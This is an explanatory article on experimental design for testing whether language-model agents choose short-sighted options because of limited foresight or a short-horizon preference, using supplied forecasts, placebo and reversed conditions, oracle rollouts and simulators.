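# Telling AI Agents the Future Consequences of Their Options to Test for Limited Foresight

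## What the test is and what it can tell apart

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, adds that agents perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy and use tools as needed. Many agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it receives. At each step, the surrounding software gives the model a description of the situation, the model writes an action, and the software carries it out. The text the model receives during the task is its context. What the model learned beforehand is its trained knowledge, which is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) calls this knowledge parametric memory.

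An agent that works through a long job will meet actions that bring a small gain now and a larger loss later. Taking such an action is short-sighted, whatever the reason. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put 16 leading models in charge of buying produce for a simulated wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. Decisions there have effects weeks later. For instance, when a delivery to a restaurant falls short, the restaurant orders less from then on. Only three of the models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

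The cause of the poor results is not obvious from the results alone. Bansal and colleagues closely studied nine models across 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 21.4% of those quarters, the models wrote that the falling orders were connected to their own shortfalls. In 3.7%, they also extended protection to every customer within three days of writing this. Some models had little left to change. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was already protecting over 90% of its customers' product lines by day 14. Current agents also aren't short-sighted in every setting. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that all 15 models in a football-management simulation lasted to the end of every horizon, and that the higher-scoring ones cut back on slow-payoff investment as the end approached, as sensible planning requires.

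One way to look for the reason is to do the forecasting for the agent. The experimenter computes in advance what each option will lead to, adds these supplied consequences to the agent's context, and checks whether its choice changes.

### Two explanations for one choice

The test compares two explanations: limited foresight, which means failing to work out what an action will lead to later, and short-horizon preference, which means giving little weight to later outcomes even when they are known. That weight is usually expressed as a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an outcome's value once for each step of delay. At γ = 1, the agent values later outcomes as much as immediate ones.

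Suppose option A gives a reward of 10 now, and option B gives 2 now and 20 five steps later. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares 10 with 2 and picks A, even if its discount factor is 1. An agent that sees all future rewards but has a discount factor of 0.6 also picks A, because it values the later 20 at 20 × 0.6⁵, or about 1.6, and B at about 3.6 in total.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, tends to treat the two explanations as one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the field encodes the planning horizon in the discount factor, so a small discount factor means a short horizon. But the two can be separated. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) specifies an agent that plans only N steps ahead, although it goes on acting forever, and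 has the discount factor as a separate parameter. Holtman proposes the short horizon as a safety feature, since such an agent will not start schemes that pay off after more than N steps. The test needs this separation because the discount factor is part of what the agent wants, while the depth of lookahead is part of how it plans.

### Why watching the choices is not enough

An observer can separate the two agents in the example by moving the late payment closer, but only because the observer already knows that one agent's foresight ends abruptly after two steps. At a delay of two steps, that agent sees the 20 and takes B, while the agent with a discount factor of 0.6 values B at 9.2 and stays with A. This method fails if foresight fades gradually instead.

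*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models an agent whose foresight fades with distance. The agent is perfectly patient, but its forecast of a future payoff is the true value plus random error, which tends to be larger for later payoffs. Because the agent knows its forecasts are noisy, it adjusts each one towards the average for payoffs of that kind. If that average is zero and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t, the agent on average treats a payoff u as worth u / (1 + αt), where α is the variance of the error at one step of delay divided by the variance of payoffs in general. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting.

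*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the same curve to model real impatience in people who give in to temptation. It is a hyperbolic discount, 1 / (1 + kd), where d is the delay and k sets how steeply value falls. When α and k are both 1, the patient agent with blurred foresight and the impatient agent with perfect foresight both value 20 delayed by five steps at about 3.3. Both value B at about 5.3 and pick A. On average, their valuations match at every other delay too.

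There is some evidence that this kind of confusion happens in practice. Gabaix and Laibson cite experiments by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys facing an abstract choice on a computer acted as if a delayed reward lost 10% of its value every second. The same monkeys discounted very little in a foraging task with the same timing. Blanchard and Hayden concluded that the monkeys appeared impulsive because they had trouble understanding the abstract task.

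Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stated the general form of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by two parts: a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, the full rule for what the agent does in every situation. The observer sees only the policy π. Any pair for which p(R) = π fits what the observer sees, and every reward function belongs to such a pair, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. The argument assumes the observer already knows the full policy and the environment, so watching for longer cannot help.

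Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would favour such silly planners. A planner that always outputs π, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, takes hardly more space to write down than π itself. The same is true of a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent in fact does. Simplicity also can't settle whether the agent is pursuing a goal or its opposite. If we take any sensible pair, reverse the reward, and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is identical and the description is barely longer. The agent that picks A may want money, or it may hate money and be reliably bad at avoiding it. This half of the argument is looser than the first, since it depends on a "reasonable" language for writing the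 descriptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. The first half is enough to rule out inferring goals from choices alone.

To resolve this ambiguity, an observer needs an assumption about the agent that the choices themselves do not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if the agent plans perfectly apart from a particular kind of randomness in its actions, then its behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines its reward function up to a constant. This is a strong result, but it cannot be used to diagnose limited foresight, because it assumes that the agent's foresight is not limited.

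Evans and colleagues assume less. Their model allows for false beliefs and temptation as well as preferences, and it often gives several possible explanations for a choice. In one example, a person takes a longer route than necessary to a vegetarian cafe. The person may be avoiding a donut shop on the shorter route, may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed, or may have chosen partly at random.

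### Telling the agent the outcomes

The two explanations predict different responses when an agent is told the consequences of its options. An agent with limited foresight no longer has to forecast once it knows that B yields 20 after five steps. Gabaix and Laibson conclude from their own model that as-if discounting would vanish if the agent were fully informed. An agent with a short-horizon preference learns nothing new, so it has no reason to change its choice. Both explanations, or neither, can also be true of an agent, which gives four cases.

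| Agent | Choice without the outcomes | Choice with the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks two steps ahead, discount factor 1 | A | B |
| Sees everything, discount factor 0.6 | A | A |
| Looks two steps ahead, discount factor 0.6 | A | A |
| Sees everything, discount factor 0.9 | B | B |

Only the first agent switches. The third agent has equally poor foresight but does not switch, so an unchanged choice does not rule out limited foresight.

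A switch tells the experimenter something about preferences too, and the amount is easy to work out. With the outcomes known, B beats A when

2 + 20γ⁵ > 10,

which means that γ⁵ has to exceed 0.4, and γ has to exceed about 0.83. An agent that switches to B therefore has a discount factor above 0.83. Had it foreseen the 20 with that discount factor, it would have picked B in the first place, and this is why the switch points to limited foresight.

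A switch sets only a lower bound on the agent's discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of 0.85 switches, yet it values the later 20 at only 8.9, less than half its face value. So a switch shows that the agent cares enough about the future to prefer B in this choice, but it may still discount considerably. The figure of 0.83 assumes that value shrinks by the same proportion at every step. Without that assumption, a switch still shows that the agent gives a payoff five steps away more than 0.4 of its full weight. For the hyperbolic curve of Evans and colleagues, this means that k is below 0.3.

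The experimenter can move the bound by changing the payoffs. If A pays a now, and B pays b now and L after n steps, an informed agent with discount factor γ prefers B when γⁿ > (a − b) / L. Cutting the late payment from 20 to 10 raises the bound from 0.83 to about 0.96, so a switch would show much more concern for the future. Raising the late payment lowers the bound, and even the agent with a discount factor of 0.6 would take B once the payment passed about 103. Whether an agent appears not to care about the future therefore always depends on the amounts offered. Experiments that measure discounting in language models directly give a better idea of what to expect.

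The test itself rests on a normative assumption, that the added text changes what the agent expects but not what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the experimenter observes only choices, with and without the text. An agent whose goal was to pick whichever option the text made look good would also switch to B. The assumption is fairly mild, though, and an experimenter can test it with a placebo condition, where the added text contains no information about delayed outcomes, and a reversed condition, where a true forecast favours the option with the earlier benefit.

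### Unable to look ahead, or not looking

If the agent switches and the assumption holds, the agent had not properly taken the late payment into account until it was told about it. The switch does not show that the agent could not have worked out the payment for itself. Gabaix and Laibson quote the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who wrote in 1890 that people may neglect the future because they lack the power to imagine what they will want, or because they are not willing to make the effort.

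Language-model agents can differ in the same way. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) describes an agent that decides at every step how far to look ahead, from zero steps up to a fixed maximum, and then uses a model of the environment to generate an imagined future of that length. If the maximum is five or more, such an agent could forecast the 20 but might choose a depth of zero and take A. If it is then told the outcome, it may switch exactly as an agent with no forecasting ability would.

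In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace many failures on long tasks to missing lookahead. They had agents answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts, and changed only the procedure for choosing the next move, keeping the language model the same. Agents that took the best-looking move at each step often fell into what the paper calls myopic traps, moves that score well immediately but lead to a poor region of the network. A procedure that first played actions forward to get sequences of future states and rewards, called rollouts, avoided many of these traps. When the experimenters forced the correct first move, the procedures performed equally well. Because the network determined where each move led, the result doesn't show whether the model could have predicted those consequences unaided.

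An agent that can look ahead but doesn't may need only an instruction to do so, while one that can't will need a simulator (a program or learned model that predicts what follows an action). To find out which kind an agent is, the experimenter can ask it to forecast the consequences of both options in a separate run where it isn't told them. A correct forecast shows that the agent can look ahead. A wrong forecast is weaker evidence that it can't, because a different prompt or more room to reason might have produced a correct one.

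### What can spoil the reading

Four problems can undermine the conclusion that an experimenter draws from telling an agent the consequences of its options. The agent may misread the information, for example by taking a single payment of 20 to mean 20 at every step, and so answer a different question. It may discount a forecast that contradicts its trained knowledge. Sun and colleagues report that models often favour their trained knowledge in such a context-memory conflict. The wording may also influence the choice, if it calls one outcome a disaster or suggests the answer the experimenter wants. Finally, the agent may identify the best option and still not take it, which is called a knowing-doing gap. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in a grid world, where a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then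 chose to walk into it.

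## Choosing the task and the comparison conditions

The choice between A and B works as a test because the experimenter knows that B is worth more in total, and an agent that doesn't look far ahead is likely to prefer A. A more realistic task needs the same two features. Its prompt also has to state the goal and the time span, and the agent has to choose wrongly often enough on its own that telling it the consequences could make a visible difference.

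### What the task needs

The experimenter usually has to build the environment to know which option is best in the long run, because real work often allows more equally good courses of action than anyone can list. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses small generated games in which a program can compute the best actions at any point.

The agent needs enough information to work out the consequences for itself, because planning ahead can't reveal a penalty that the rules never mention. In Mystery Grid, an environment that Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built for *UltraHorizon*, five symbols have hidden effects on the agent's score or energy, and the agent has to discover them by trial. An agent that walks onto a harmful symbol may not know the rule yet, in which case a forecast would stop it by supplying a missing fact. GridWorld, one of the games in *LUMINA*, avoids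 this problem because its prompt gives the size of the grid, the start, the goal, the position of every hole and the penalty for stepping into one. The agent could in principle plan the whole route.

The GridWorld prompt also tells the agent to reach the goal in as few moves as possible and states how many moves it has. Without a stated time span, a short-sighted choice would be ambiguous. Suppose the prompt for A and B doesn't say how long the task lasts. If the task ends after three steps, A is the right choice, because the 20 never arrives. An agent that only suspects an early end also has a reason to pick A. If it expects a 20% chance of the task ending at each step, it values the late payment at 20 × 0.8⁵, or about 6.6, and B at about 8.6 in total. It may be perfectly patient and far-sighted and still behave like an agent with a discount factor of 0.8.

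A forecast can reveal how long the task will last. An agent told that "B pays 20 after five steps" can infer that at least five steps remain, and it may switch to B for that reason alone. Every version of the prompt should therefore state how many steps remain and that the goal is to maximize the total payoff over all of them.

Agents may rarely fail a task even when it offers a tempting early reward. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave eight mostly older models a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At any of 20 steps, the agent could take a reward of 1 and end the run, or it could wait until the end for a reward of 2. With a constant discount factor γ per step, waiting from the start makes sense only if γ²⁰ is above 0.5, so γ must be above about 0.97. Across 84,540 runs, 82.4%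 of agents waited to the end, so telling them the consequences of each option could have raised that figure by at most 17.6 percentage points.

Failures in this task are also weak evidence of limited foresight, because an agent may foresee the second marshmallow and still give in to play its assigned role. In some runs, the prompt told the agent to act as a child or an older person, or to crave marshmallows. Among agents that gave in, 53.8% of those playing a child cited impulse or craving, and 63.8% of those playing an older person cited costs and benefits.

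Current models may succeed at tasks that earlier models failed. Luo and colleagues reported in September 2025 that people outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other models on their tasks, but newer models have since replaced all five. Some current models, such as GPT-6 Astra in the wholesale simulation, already perform so well that a forecast could help them little. The experimenter should first run a pilot without any added text, on the exact model the study will use.

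If the model nearly always picks B in the pilot, the task needs to demand more foresight without becoming harder in other ways. Luo and colleagues lengthened Mystery Grid by raising the number of symbols from one to five, and scores fell, but the extra symbols also added rules to discover. Moving B's late payment from five steps away to ten changes less, though an informed agent then needs a discount factor of about 0.91, rather than about 0.83, to prefer B.

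The experimenter should record which option the agent chooses at the decision, as well as whether it completes the task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. Rakhsha and colleagues found that models with a success rate near zero still chose a best action at more than 60% of steps. A forecast could therefore correct the one short-sighted decision in a run but leave the success rate unchanged because the agent made an error at another step.

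### Myopic traps in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues measured a single decision of this kind in their knowledge graph, a network of facts in which points stand for people, places and other things, and links stand for relations between them. The agent starts at the thing the question names and follows links until it reaches the answer. Questions in the WebQSP collection usually need one or two steps, while those in ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) typically need two to four. The third collection, GrailQA, combines relations in more complex ways. For every question, the agent received a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer.

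The experimenters then looked for myopic traps among the possible first moves. A high-scoring move counted as a trap if it made the answer unreachable or left it much further away than another first move would. Each question also had to have at least one first move that could lead to the answer. They identified traps using only the graph and the scores. Defining a trap as whatever agents got wrong would have guaranteed the result.

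The study compared four ways of choosing a move:

- Step-by-step choice takes the move with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far and extends them.
- Lookahead plays every move forward to a depth of two steps in the true graph, choosing the later move by its immediate score, and takes the move with the highest total.
- FLARE, the method that the paper proposes, runs 16 simulations per decision, each up to three steps deep. A language model scores whole simulated paths, and the procedure passes those scores back to the moves that began them. The agent then makes one move and plans again.

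In the table, accuracy on CWQ is an average over four language models and two agent frameworks. The other columns combine the three collections.

| Procedure | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error | Accuracy on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
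| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Beam search chose traps more often than step-by-step choice, even though it explores more paths. It ranks paths by the sum of their immediate scores, so a trap with a high score stays near the top. Beam search still had higher final accuracy, which is another reason to measure the decision separately from the outcome. With FLARE, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4o with step-by-step choice in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points in the other.

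Wang and colleagues forced the procedures to start with either a correct move or a trap. The procedures performed equally well after a correct move, and all of them failed after a trap. The equal performance is better evidence that the first move caused most of the difference between them, since some traps put the answer out of reach by definition. But many of these questions take four steps or fewer, so a correct start leaves few later decisions to get wrong. In a task that runs for weeks, a poor result could come from mistakes at many different points.

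The paper also proves that step-by-step choice can lose by any amount. The proof needs only two moves. The immediate score favours move a, which leads to nothing, while move b leads to a reward of M one step later. Step-by-step choice gets 0 however large M is. Beam search with room for B paths fails in the same way when there are B + 1 decoys. Looking one step ahead solves this case, but any fixed lookahead can fail if the reward lies just beyond it. If an agent looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, and no single reward is larger than R, there are environments in which it loses at least

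R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 21 steps and a lookahead of four, the loss is at least 4R.

These proofs concern procedures that rank moves by immediate scores, and Wang and colleagues treat the reasoning of language models as one such procedure. This assumption is questionable for a model that writes out future consequences as it reasons, and some of the paper's results are evidence against it. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a standard agent that alternates reasoning with actions completed 61.3% of tasks without FLARE and 77.8% with it. An agent trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to think before acting completed 77.4% with no added search procedure.

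Adding lookahead to an agent differs from telling it the outcomes. In the lookahead procedure, a program adds up the scores along each simulated path, gives later scores full weight, and takes the move with the highest total. The language model never reads about that future or decides how much it matters. The drop in traps from 55.6% to 23.6% shows that step-by-step choice lacked useful information about the next steps. It can't reveal whether the model has a short-horizon preference, because the program weighs the scores. When the model is told the consequences, it has to weigh them itself.

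### Six versions of the prompt

The experimenter gives the same choice with different added text. The table shows six conditions for options A and B. Each prompt states the payment rules, that six steps remain, and that the aim is the largest total. The last column gives the choice expected from an agent that looks two steps ahead and has a discount factor of 1.

| Condition | Added text | Expected choice |
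|---|---|---|
| No added text | None | A |
| Supplied consequences | "A pays 10 now and nothing later. B pays 2 now and 20 after five steps." | B |
| Placebo | "A has label 10 now and no label later. B has label 2 now and label 20 after five steps." | A |
| Reversed (the late payment is really 5) | "A pays 10 now and nothing later. B pays 2 now and 5 after five steps." | A |
| Near-term outcomes only | "A pays 10 now. B pays 2 now." | A |
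| Instruction to think ahead | "Before you choose, work out what each option leads to over all remaining steps." | A, or B if the agent can look further when asked |

The baseline is the prompt with no added text. Comparing it directly with the prompt that supplies the consequences mixes two effects, because the second prompt gives the agent both new information and more text.

The placebo condition separates the effect of knowing the consequences from the effect of reading more text. Extra text can lower a model's performance even if nothing in it is distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), experimenters padded exam questions to 30,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. Llama 3.1 8B could still retrieve all the relevant evidence for 970 of 1,000 questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the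 padding was blank space. Extra text can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models used up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems and scored 9% to 15% lower on one mathematics benchmark.

Meaningless text sometimes improves a model's accuracy. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the model Kimi K2 had to recall two facts and add them. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 35.6% when 50 counting numbers came between the question and the answer. Filler before the question did not help, so the placebo text should go exactly where the forecast would go.

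The content of the filler matters too. In a multiplication test in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most kinds of filler badly disrupted the answers. When at least a quarter of the filler consisted of animal words, the model wrote such long outputs that the server timed out. On a different arithmetic task, filler had no effect on the same model. Ordinary sentences laid out like the forecast are therefore a safer placebo than random strings. A forecast of a few lines will probably disturb a model much less than 30,000 tokens of padding, but because the effect can go in either direction, the experimenter has to measure it on the task being used.

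In the condition with near-term outcomes only, the agent gets accurate and relevant numbers that stop before the late payment. If this text moves as many agents to B as the full forecast does, information about the late payment did not cause the switch. The agents may have misunderstood the immediate payments until they read the text, or any concrete figures may have made them more careful. The text could also push agents towards A by drawing attention to the 10. If this were the only comparison, the full forecast's effect would then look larger than it is, so the study also needs the placebo.

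The instruction to think ahead does not describe any outcomes. If it works as well as the forecast, the agent could forecast outcomes itself but had not been doing so. The instruction also controls for the possibility that a forecast works mainly by reminding the agent that later steps count. It should not praise patience, since that would recommend option B.

An agent given such an instruction may explain its choices more thoughtfully without changing them. Bogdanov and colleagues required some of their agents to question themselves before acting. Of these agents, 36.1% of those that gave in cited costs and benefits, compared with 32.6% where self-questioning was optional. Among agents that could see what their peers were doing, 5.0% of those that gave in cited their peers as the reason, but seeing peers had almost no effect on how many gave in. The experimenter should count the choices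 and treat the stated reasons as secondary evidence.

### Why the reversed forecast has to be true

The reversed condition detects an agent that treats any forecast as a hint to be patient. Such an agent picks B after reading the normal forecast, as a well-informed agent would. It also picks B when the late payment is only 5, even though B is then worth 7 in total and A is worth 10.

The experimenter has to change the payment itself as well as the forecast. If the forecast says B will pay 5 but B still pays 20, the result is hard to interpret. An agent might pick B because it worked out from the rules that the forecast is wrong, which would look the same as blind patience. An agent that trusts the forecast and picks A earns less because it believed the experimenter. If the task involves repeated decisions, the agent will see the 20 arrive and have good reason to ignore later forecasts.

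A short-sighted agent picks A in the changed environment anyway, so picking A there is not evidence that an agent understood the forecast. The condition can reveal a bias towards B, but the experimenter also needs to run the changed environment without a forecast to see how often agents pick B unaided. A more precise version tries several late payments between 5 and 20. The two options have equal totals when the late payment is 8, so a patient agent that uses the forecast should switch options near that value.

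### Crossing the forecast with other kinds of help

An agent may also choose badly because it has lost track of its present situation, and a forecast can inadvertently correct this. For example, an agent told "If you sell five crates today, you will have two left" can infer that it has seven now. To separate the effects of information about the present and information about the future, the experimenter can cross them, testing the agent with each alone, with both, and with neither.

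*LUMINA* is a useful model for the comparison conditions. Rakhsha and colleagues gave agents three kinds of help from an oracle, a program that always supplies correct information. Planning help describes a small next task on a best route. State help summarises the agent's current situation. History pruning deletes the record of earlier steps, and it requires state help because otherwise the agent would not know where it was. That leaves six possible combinations. All the help is derived from information already in the prompt and the history, so it saves the agent computation without revealing hidden facts.

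The agents played three games. In ListWorld, they delete items from a list, working from left to right, until it matches a target. Each deletion shifts the positions of the items after it. In TreeWorld, they search a branching structure for a particular value, and they can see new branches only by opening them. In GridWorld, they walk to a goal while avoiding holes. The table gives the success rates (%) of four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, averaged over tasks of different lengths.

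| Game | Model | No help | Planning | State | Planning and state | State and pruning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListWorld | 4B | 12 | 12 | 18 | 21 | 29 | 30 |
| ListWorld | 8B | 12 | 15 | 21 | 23 | 35 | 51 |
| ListWorld | 14B | 12 | 14 | 19 | 29 | 62 | 70 |
| ListWorld | 32B | 17 | 19 | 30 | 33 | 53 | 64 |
| TreeWorld | 4B | 24 | 34 | 29 | 37 | 54 | 72 |
| TreeWorld | 8B | 20 | 36 | 25 | 51 | 46 | 58 |
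| TreeWorld | 14B | 63 | 81 | 85 | 96 | 79 | 87 |
| TreeWorld | 32B | 49 | 65 | 93 | 97 | 66 | 82 |
| GridWorld | 4B | 38 | 75 | 43 | 86 | 43 | 81 |
| GridWorld | 8B | 51 | 70 | 80 | 95 | 81 | 69 |
| GridWorld | 14B | 81 | 91 | 66 | 94 | 59 | 71 |
| GridWorld | 32B | 73 | 96 | 88 | 98 | 76 | 81 |

The effect of one kind of help often depended on which other kinds the model had. Planning help alone raised the 32B model's success in TreeWorld by 16 points, but by only 4 points when the model also had state help. Testing planning help alone would not have shown that most of the difficulty lay in keeping track of the state. For the 14B model in GridWorld, state help alone lowered success from 81% to 66%, but raised it slightly when the model also had planning help.

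Correct help can make an agent perform much worse. In ListWorld, planning help alone cut GPT-4o's success rate from 68% to 28%, while planning and state help together raised it to 83%. So if a true forecast makes an agent's choices worse, the agent isn't necessarily indifferent to the future.

The raw figures are a poor basis for comparing model sizes. In GridWorld, the 32B model starts at 73% and can gain at most 27 points, while the 4B model can gain 62. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore also compared the models using longer tasks for the larger ones, which brought unaided success to about 30% for every model in ListWorld and TreeWorld, and about 75% in GridWorld. Planning help then improved success by roughly the same amount at every size, and larger models tended to gain more from state help. Pruning helped the 4B and 8B models and hurt the two larger ones on average, although all four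 gained from it in the full ListWorld results.

The planning help in *LUMINA* gives the agent a next task but doesn't describe what would follow from the alternatives. An obedient agent would carry out that task even if it cared nothing for later rewards. The experiment is therefore more useful for designing studies than for judging whether the models had limited foresight.

When a test supplies consequences, the two most useful factors to cross are whether the agent gets the forecast and whether it gets a summary of the current state. If the forecast helps only when the summary is missing, the agent had probably lost track of its situation. That explanation is much less likely if the forecast helps equally with and without the summary. Running these four combinations in both the normal and the reversed environment gives eight versions. Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations.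 Bogdanov and colleagues crossed four factors and had 64 combinations for each model.

Rakhsha and colleagues found that models did worse when the worked examples in the prompt had a different format from the information the models received during the run. Each condition therefore needs examples in its own format. The examples with forecasts should include some in which the earlier payment is the better choice.

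## Computing the consequences and writing them down

For options A and B, the experimenter can work out the consequences from the payment rules alone, because the agent has no further choices to make. In most tasks the agent does have later choices, and the consequences of an action depend on them.

Suppose an agent runs a factory and can skip today's maintenance on a machine. Skipping saves 10 now, but the machine will break down on day 6, which costs 30, unless the agent services it on day 3 for 4. If the forecast assumes the best later actions, the agent pays for the service and skipping gains 10 − 4 = 6. If the forecast assumes that the agent never services the machine, skipping loses 30 − 10 = 20. Whether the forecast favours skipping therefore depends on which later actions it assumes.

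### Choosing the later actions

A forecast's continuation policy is the rule it assumes for choosing all later actions. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual definition of an action's value, which is the expected discounted reward from taking the action and then following a given policy. An action such as skipping maintenance therefore has no definite value until the experimenter picks a continuation policy.

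Assuming the best later actions shows which option a perfect planner would take. But an agent that forgets the service on day 3 will suffer the breakdown, so this forecast would encourage it to make an expensive mistake. The experimenter can instead use the agent's own behaviour as the continuation policy. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training software agents, does this by restoring a saved point in a run, together with the agent's context at that point, and letting the agent carry on from there. If such runs show that the agent services the machine with probability p, skipping is worth on average

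6p − 20(1 − p) = 26p − 20,

which is positive only when p is above about 0.77.

But reading the forecast may change what the agent does. If it learns that the machine will break down on day 6, it may service the machine on day 3, which makes the forecast false. A conditional forecast avoids this problem, such as "If you skip maintenance and never service the machine, you save 10 now and lose 30 on day 6." This forecast is true whatever the agent does. The experimenter still can't be sure how to score an agent that skips maintenance, because skipping is good planning if the agent intends to service the machine later.

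The simplest way to test foresight is to let a program take all the later actions by a fixed rule, and to describe that rule in every version of the prompt. If the program never services the machine, skipping always loses 20, so an agent trying to maximize its total should do the maintenance.

### Playing the options forward in a copy

The most accurate forecasts come from the true environment. The procedure has five steps:

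1. Pause the run just before the decision and save the complete state of the environment.
2. Make a copy for each option, and take a different option in each copy.
3. Play every copy forward under the continuation policy to the same end point.
4. Record the states and rewards along the way.
5. Return to the saved state, give the agent the results, and let it choose.

Each recorded future is an oracle rollout. In a small game, the state is a few numbers that a program can copy instantly. When an agent works on a computer, the state is harder to copy because it includes both the files on disk and the memory of running programs. If the experimenter restores only the files, a running program may still have file contents in memory that are no longer on disk.

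Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured how long it takes to fully restore a software-repair agent to an earlier state. Copying the files, restarting the agent and repeating all its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds, and copying accounted for only 4% of that time. Two systems that save a whole virtual machine took between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds. DeltaBox, which records only what has changed since the last save, took about 2 milliseconds. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, cut the time to clone a running session of a chip-design program with a large memory from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds. The copies share all memory that neither has changed, and the method doesn't need administrator rights.

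Playing the copies forward now usually takes longer than making them. Yu and colleagues report that a language model with 4 billion parameters takes 3 to 6 seconds to reason and act once. With two options, 20 rollouts per option and 20 steps per rollout, the model has to act 800 times, which takes 40 to 80 minutes if the rollouts run one after another. A policy that picks random moves is far quicker, and played over 1,000 rollouts of the number puzzle 2048 in less than 3 seconds. Yu and colleagues use this policy to estimate values during training and accept that the estimates are worse. In a forecast, random play could reverse the ranking of the options. If a random policy services the machine half the time, skipping is worth 26 × 0.5 − 20 = −7, whereas under the best policy it is worth 6.

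A copy of the game can also reveal things the agent could not have worked out by planning. In 2048, a new tile appears in a random place after every move. If the copy inherits the state of the random number generator, the rollout will show where the next tiles will appear in the real game. The experimenter should therefore give the copies fresh random numbers. Using the same fresh numbers for every option also makes the comparison fairer, since no option then looks better through luck alone.

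Copying the environment is the best method when the experimenter controls all of it. It fails when the task involves outside systems, such as a live website where the agent can place an order that nobody can undo.

### Writing down outcomes that are already known

Sometimes the experimenter knows the outcomes without running anything, as with A and B. Writing them down takes almost no effort, and the text can be short. This works best when the rules are simple and certain enough to check by hand.

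Records of earlier runs can also supply outcomes, but those outcomes depend on the continuation policy followed in those runs. Suppose the factory's records contain ten cases of skipped maintenance, and in nine of them a careful operator serviced the machine on day 3. The average result is a gain of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4. An agent that never services machines would lose 20 if it skipped maintenance because of this average.

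A language model can extract such information automatically. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) had a model write short facts, such as the position of a hole in a grid, after each run. They then replayed the run and kept a fact only if it helped the model predict what happened next. They also dropped facts that the following run contradicted. They describe the replay check as a heuristic, and a fact that fits one run by coincidence could pass it.

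These facts helped the agent plan, but many of them can't serve as the consequences we supply in the test. A hole's position, for example, is a fact about the present, and the agent still has to work out which route leads into it. To test foresight, the summary should state the result of each option: "If you go right, you fall into a hole after three moves."

### Using a simulator's prediction

When the experimenter can neither copy the environment nor look up the outcomes, a simulator has to predict them. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as the simulator in a system called WebDreamer. For each action a web agent is considering, the model describes how the page would change. To look further ahead, it proposes a next action on the predicted page and describes its result too.

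Simulating actions can be faster than trying them out. On three test websites, tasks took 3 to 4 minutes with WebDreamer and 12 to 16 minutes with a search that tried actions on the real site, resetting it each time. Simulation still uses a lot of computation, however. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, found that WebDreamer processed about seven times as much text as an agent without a simulator. Their own system, which writes each imagined future in one pass, processed a little over twice as much.

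Before building that system, Mei and colleagues tested how well three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B) understood websites and desktop programs.

| Task | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the true next page from two similar pages | 100 | 77–86% |
| Pick the more promising of two partial runs | 98 | 84–87% |
| Write a full plan that agrees with a tutorial | 40 | 50–65% |
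| Write the same plan with tutorials to consult | 40 | 85–95% |

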